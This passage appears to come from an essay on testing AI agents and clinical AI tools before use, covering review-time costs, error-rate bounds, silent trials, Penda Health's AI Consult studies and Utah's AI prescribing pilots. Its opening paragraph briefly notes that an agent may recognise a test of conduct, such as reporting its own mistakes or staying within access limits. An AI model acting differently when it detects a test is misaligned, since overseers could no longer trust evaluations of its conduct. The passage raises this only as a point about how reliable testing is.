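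A silent trial of a sepsis model did not have this problem, because the model calculated its risk score the same way whether or not it was being tested. An agent's ability to recognize a test probably matters most when the test measures conduct, such as whether the agent reports its own mistakes or stays within its access limits. It matters less for accuracy, because recognizing that a tax workbook is a test does not give the agent the right figures, although it might lead the agent to check its work more carefully.

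### Comparison with the 2010s

The history of the 2010s is a poor guide to how widely professionals will use agents, though it is much more useful for judging how far professionals can rely on them. Three of the earlier obstacles have clearly shrunk. The first is the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. Nobody connected Watson to MD Anderson's new records software, but an agent can often operate a program through the same screen an employee uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. A hospital could still refuse to give an agent a login, but it might not need a long engineering project to connect one.

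An agent that can research, draft, fill in forms and format the result can also be used for far more of a lawyer's work than document review software could, even if it does some of these tasks badly.

Trying an agent also costs little. An average task in GDPval took an expert about $361 worth of time, and GPT-5 attempted it for less than a dollar. Clinics had to buy equipment to use IDx-DR, but an accountant can try an agent on last year's workbook immediately, without buying any. The most capable models cost more, and Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

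Local conditions still matter. The puzzle results varied by 37 percentage points depending on the software around the model, and in GDPval a better prompt alone raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. A law firm with its own document system, templates and house rules has a setup that no public benchmark has tested. A model might do better or worse there than its published score, much as one sepsis model did across nine hospitals.

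Responsibility has changed least, because a lawyer or auditor still has to answer for the result and so has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what that does to the time saved. On average an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the whole task by hand if the attempt isn't good enough:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (share of attempts that fail × expert's time)

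The first row below uses their results for GPT-5. The other two apply the same formula to hypothetical better models that are equally fast.

| Attempts that are good enough | Expected time | Speed-up over the expert alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times as fast as the experts, but review and rework reduced the gain in speed to about 12%. Even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each attempt. These estimates somewhat understate the time the models could save, because an expert could often repair a weak attempt instead of starting again, reviewers would get quicker with practice, and firms review their employees' work too.

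Skipping the review would save the most time, but it is risky because some of the failures are serious. Other experts judged most of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's to be usable or better, but rated about 29% of it unfit for use. This included about 3% that would have been catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, nearly 2% of all its work was in the worst group. Current models probably make such mistakes less often, but before a firm stops checking, it has to know how much less often they make them on its own kind of work.

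## Evidence needed before an agent is called ready for use

A firm needs a claim precise enough to test before it can measure how often an agent makes serious mistakes on the firm's kind of work. A claim that an agent is "ready for use" should specify the use, because an agent may be ready to sort a café's receipts but not to prepare a bank's accounts.

### A complete claim

In a complete claim of readiness, the maker specifies the task, the cases, the users, the alternative to the agent and the consequences of an error. If the maker leaves one out, almost any result can count as a success afterwards. The table shows a typical vague claim rewritten more precisely. The figures are illustrative, and a firm would choose its own before the test.

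| Part of the claim | "Closes the books like an accountant" | A version that someone can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Closing the books | For 12 months in a row, record every transaction, reconcile every account and list whatever remains unresolved |
| Cases | Not stated | Shops and restaurants with one currency and up to 500 transactions a month |
| Users | Not stated | Bookkeepers with a day's training, who spend up to two hours a month checking the result |
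| Alternative | "An accountant" | The same bookkeepers without the agent |
| Cost of an error | Not stated | A company fails if its year-end accounts contain an error above $1,000, and one invented transaction ends the test |

The agent passes if no more companies fail with it than without it and the total cost per company, including checking, is lower.

Each of the five premises of the argument from test to use needs evidence: the test measured this task, the score holds for these cases, these users do better with the agent, someone will be accountable for its errors, and the gain exceeds the cost. It makes sense to collect this evidence in order of increasing risk, starting with old cases, where a mistake harms nobody.

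Incomplete claims are still common. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure came from 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent-care doctors mostly decide what treatment to start, whereas renewing a prescription mainly requires checking whether anything has changed that makes it unsafe to continue. The figure also doesn't show whether the remaining 1% were harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes.

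### Scoring on local cases

People who gain nothing from a good result should first score the agent on the organisation's own past cases. An accounting firm could give the agent last year's records from 60 clients, whose books its staff have since closed and corrected, and let it work through them from January to December without help. If the agent gives up on a client's books, the firm should count that as a failure. The firm should also repeat some of the runs, since one success doesn't show that the agent will succeed every time.

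The firm should stop here if more companies fail with the agent than with its own bookkeepers, or if the bookkeepers can't spot the agent's errors in the two hours they will have.

Suppose instead that none of the 60 companies fails. The true failure rate could still be almost 5%. If each case goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n independent cases all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible error rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

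p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Cases, none with an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of such a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The true error rate may be far below these limits, but an error-free record alone can't show that. One error in 100 cases raises the limit to about 4.7%.

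The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. Sixty companies over 12 months produce 720 monthly closes, and counting each as a separate case would lower the limit to 0.4%. But an agent that misrecords a loan payment in January will probably do so again in February, so it is safer to count 60 cases. The test cases must also resemble future ones, and the scorers must notice every error. If they notice only half, an agent with no recorded errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of almost 6%.

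### Silent trials in practice

A silent trial on live cases comes next. This is harder to arrange for an agent than for a model that only produces a score, because an agent can change the records it works on. The accounting firm would have to give the agent a fresh copy of each client's ledger every night, so that nothing it writes reaches the real books. The firm should also keep the same version of the model throughout the trial, save every output with the time it arrived, and record cases where a file was missing or the answer came too late to be useful.

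Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, provides an example of what people can learn from hidden output. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window the clinician must acknowledge. AI Consult only gives advice, so it isn't an agent, but an agent can be tested the same way.

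*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool for half its clinicians and ran it in "shadow mode", with its output hidden, for the rest. Penda started both at the same time, so this wasn't a silent trial before launch, but the hidden output showed that the tool would have begun with a red alert in 45% to 50% of visits. A clinic that knew this before launch could decide whether its staff had time for so many interruptions.

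Penda missed one fault in testing. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its responses slowed and often came too late. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians at work, then rewrote the software so that responses took under three seconds on average. A silent trial with the full number of users could have exposed the problem earlier, because the load on the system is the same whether or not clinicians see the responses.

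Silent trials also raise an ethical problem. Staff filed safety reports on five patients whose clinicians could not see AI Consult. For three of them, the tool had produced hidden red alerts that might have prevented the lapse in care. One of the patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. Penda had a good reason to use a comparison group, because it didn't yet know whether the alerts improved care. But a hospital that runs a silent trial should decide in advance whether an independent doctor will review the most urgent alerts in time to act on them.

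An organisation should stop the process at the silent trial if the system does clearly worse on live cases than on stored ones, as the Toronto kidney model did, or produces more alerts than staff could handle. The organisation can then repair the system and start the trial again.

### Professionals with and without the tool

The next step is to let some professionals see the output and compare them with colleagues who don't see it. Korom and colleagues did this at 15 Penda clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to have AI Consult. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits (39,849 in the abstract, but 39,579 when the two groups are added together). A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians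 had the tool.

The error rates below follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Visits with an error from March, without and with the tool | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's history | 28% and 19% | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% and 31% | 14% | 10% |
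| Diagnosis | 35% and 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% and 49% | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda noticed that clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the other group would have. In March, it began having respected colleagues explain the tool and coach others, and showing each clinician how their share of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while the equivalent share in the other group stayed at about 40%.

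The coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so clinicians were using a better tool in March. Either way, the lesson for a buyer is that installing AI Consult and training staff once did little for diagnosis and treatment.

The study has other weaknesses. The doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They judged only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a real drawback in a busy clinic. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference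 that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patients' outcomes instead of reviewing notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

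After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a smaller benefit. An expert panel again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

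The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 responses that came with red alerts. It judged 92% safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% plainly unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's own staff had earlier checked 99 responses from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. The samples differ because the trial's contained only responses with red alerts. But even if 1.1% of the earlier responses had been plainly unsafe, a check of 99 would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

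Clinicians followed the red-alert advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about how far to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why better advice led to so little measurable change for patients.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A single case can't show how often the tool helps. To measure that, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians used it with patients whose clinicians didn't.

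A tool should not be released if a comparison of this kind shows that professionals do worse with it, or that the gain is too small for the extra time. An unclear result is harder to act on. Penda has decent reasons to keep AI Consult, because it cost about four cents per patient to run, the trial found no serious harm caused by it, and the notes improved, but it has not yet been shown to make patients recover more often.

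Two reporting standards help readers judge such studies. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early, small-scale tests of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it report the intended use, the users and their training, how people worked with the system, any malfunctions or harm, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report the exact version of the system, how they dealt with missing or poor inputs, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, so readers can see that they tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

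These standards govern what researchers disclose and don't set a pass mark. A trial of a useless tool can comply perfectly.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than Penda by letting AI systems issue some prescriptions themselves. A state office and the relevant professional regulator can together relax particular state rules for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with possible extensions.

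The arrangement addresses responsibility for errors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under the licence of a named doctor, who is the official prescriber. The company must carry insurance that covers harm from the AI or insure itself, and patients keep their usual right to sue. A release should stop if nobody will accept such terms. It should also stop if the named doctor has no time to check the work or no power to switch the system off, because the doctor's signature would then be only a formality.

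Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of doctors' liability, pointed out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can't waive federal rules. She asked whether the newest system counts as a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

That system, which belongs to Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot on October 5, 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their face and provide health information. The AI can choose only from a list of approved topical treatments. Oversight loosens in three stages.

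| Stage | Patients | Doctor's review | Highest plausible rate of serious errors, if the doctor finds none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | 3.0% |
| 2 | Next 500 | Afterwards, every day | 0.6% |
| 1 and 2 together | 600 | As above | 0.5% |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An error rate of 0.5% would mean 50 serious errors in the next 10,000 patients. The first two stages provide almost no information about harms that affect one patient in 10,000, because there is a 94% chance that none of the 600 patients would suffer one. Such harms might include a severe allergic reaction to a cream, or a skin cancer that the system mistakes for acne. A doctor who reviews a prescription the same day could also miss a reaction that appears weeks later.

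Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, refers in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* to more than 10,000 test cases from before the launch. If a careful reviewer had found no serious errors in them, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.03%, but Fadul did not give an error count. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, they would disagree with the treatment of about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage. Many of these disagreements may be over which of two reasonable creams to use, so dangerous disagreements need to be counted separately.

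Doctors' agreement with the AI may also overstate its safety if they see its choice first. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. Nolla could check for this by asking some doctors to choose a treatment before they see the recommendation.

The pilot's design is sensible for its purpose. A poor choice of acne cream seldom does lasting damage, and a clinician can change it after one of the weekly check-ins. Utah's office says pilots normally have to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians, and a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. A staged release should also have a rule for single events, so that one serious error among the first 100 patients keeps the release at that stage, however good the average is.

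Success with acne would not justify extending the system to every other treatment. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control. Contraceptive pills containing oestrogen can in rare cases cause dangerous blood clots, and a clean record with 600 acne patients would be no evidence that the system can recognise the women at risk.

More varied work also requires evidence from more cases. Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the original rule, it could advance after 250 renewals in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. The state has since changed the requirement to 250 renewals for each group of drugs, so if none contains an error, the plausible error rate within that group is at most about 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including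 flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason for the first phase, but the board was worried about renewals without enough clinical oversight, which are mainly a risk in the later phases.

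### Monitoring and new models

After release, someone has to keep looking for errors that the earlier tests were too small to reveal. In the second phase of the Doctronic pilot, a clinician still has to review renewals soon after the AI issues them. Reviewers switch to a random sample in the third phase, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts at about 10% of renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals contain about ten dangerous ones. The sample would include one of these on average, with a 37% chance of including none. Reviewers could catch more of them with little extra work by checking more of the complicated cases and fewer of the simple ones.

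Staff reports are no substitute for such samples. In ten weeks Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports across both groups, while the doctors who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in about half the visits they rated. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm, but a clinic that relied on staff reports would hardly know about them. Britain's largest audit firms have a similar problem, since they count the users of their tools but do not measure the effect on audit quality.

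A new model can make the earlier evidence obsolete. Penda can replace GPT-4o without rebuilding AI Consult, but the trial tested only one version. Suppose an old model gets five of 100 saved cases wrong, and a new one gets those five right but four others wrong. The score rises from 95 to 96, but what the staff had learned about when to be careful is now out of date.

Before replacing one version of an agent with another, the organisation should run both on the same saved cases and examine each case that only the new one gets wrong. It should then run the new version on live cases for a short time without using its output. If the new version makes a kind of serious error that the old one didn't, the organisation should keep the old one. This works only if the contract prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice. With either version, the organisation should go back to checking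 every case if the error rate in its samples exceeds the limit in the original claim.

Repeating a full trial for every update isn't realistic. More than a year passed between the first patient in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues and the publication of the results, and by then AI companies had released much stronger models.

### The cost of waiting

This testing takes time, and patients remain exposed to the errors of current care in the meantime. Reviewing doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of Penda's visits without AI Consult. Before the randomised results came out, Robert Korom of Penda told Time that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

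In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz puts the avoidable cost of patients not taking their medicines as prescribed at over $100 billion a year. Easier renewals could save only part of that, because people also stop for other reasons, such as side effects.

Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, a rough calculation suggests that waiting six months for more evidence would allow about 1,000 preventable failures. But the trial's range for those six months runs from 2,600 prevented failures to 200 extra ones, so a hasty release could also do harm.

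The best reply to the objection is that the evidence required should depend on how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. Utah's office follows this principle when it decides what to allow. A lawyer can let an agent draft an internal memo after a few trial runs, because a colleague can correct it the next day. An agent that files court documents or sets the dose of a blood thinner needs far more testing. On this view, many low-risk tools could skip the silent trial and go into use with a person checking the output.

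This reply is weak when the harm is rare and severe. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events such as hospitalisation and death. The principle therefore requires the most evidence where it is hardest to collect. Supervised use can supply some of the cases if someone records what the system recommended before the doctor corrected it, but reviewing 100,000 cases would be very expensive.

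It also assumes that people can tell in advance which errors are small. A wrong charge of $20 is trivial to reverse for one customer and costly for 100,000. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) accepts that renewing stable prescriptions may look like a modest step, but calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". A rule based only on the harm from the AI's errors leaves out the harm of doing nothing. For a patient who can't get an appointment with a dermatologist, the alternative to an imperfect prescription may be no treatment.

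It is partly justified to require 3,000 error-free prescriptions from software when nobody requires them from a newly qualified doctor. The doctor has had years of supervised practice. One doctor's recurring error also affects only that doctor's patients, while the same error in an AI system can reach every clinic using the system before the first weekly review finds it.
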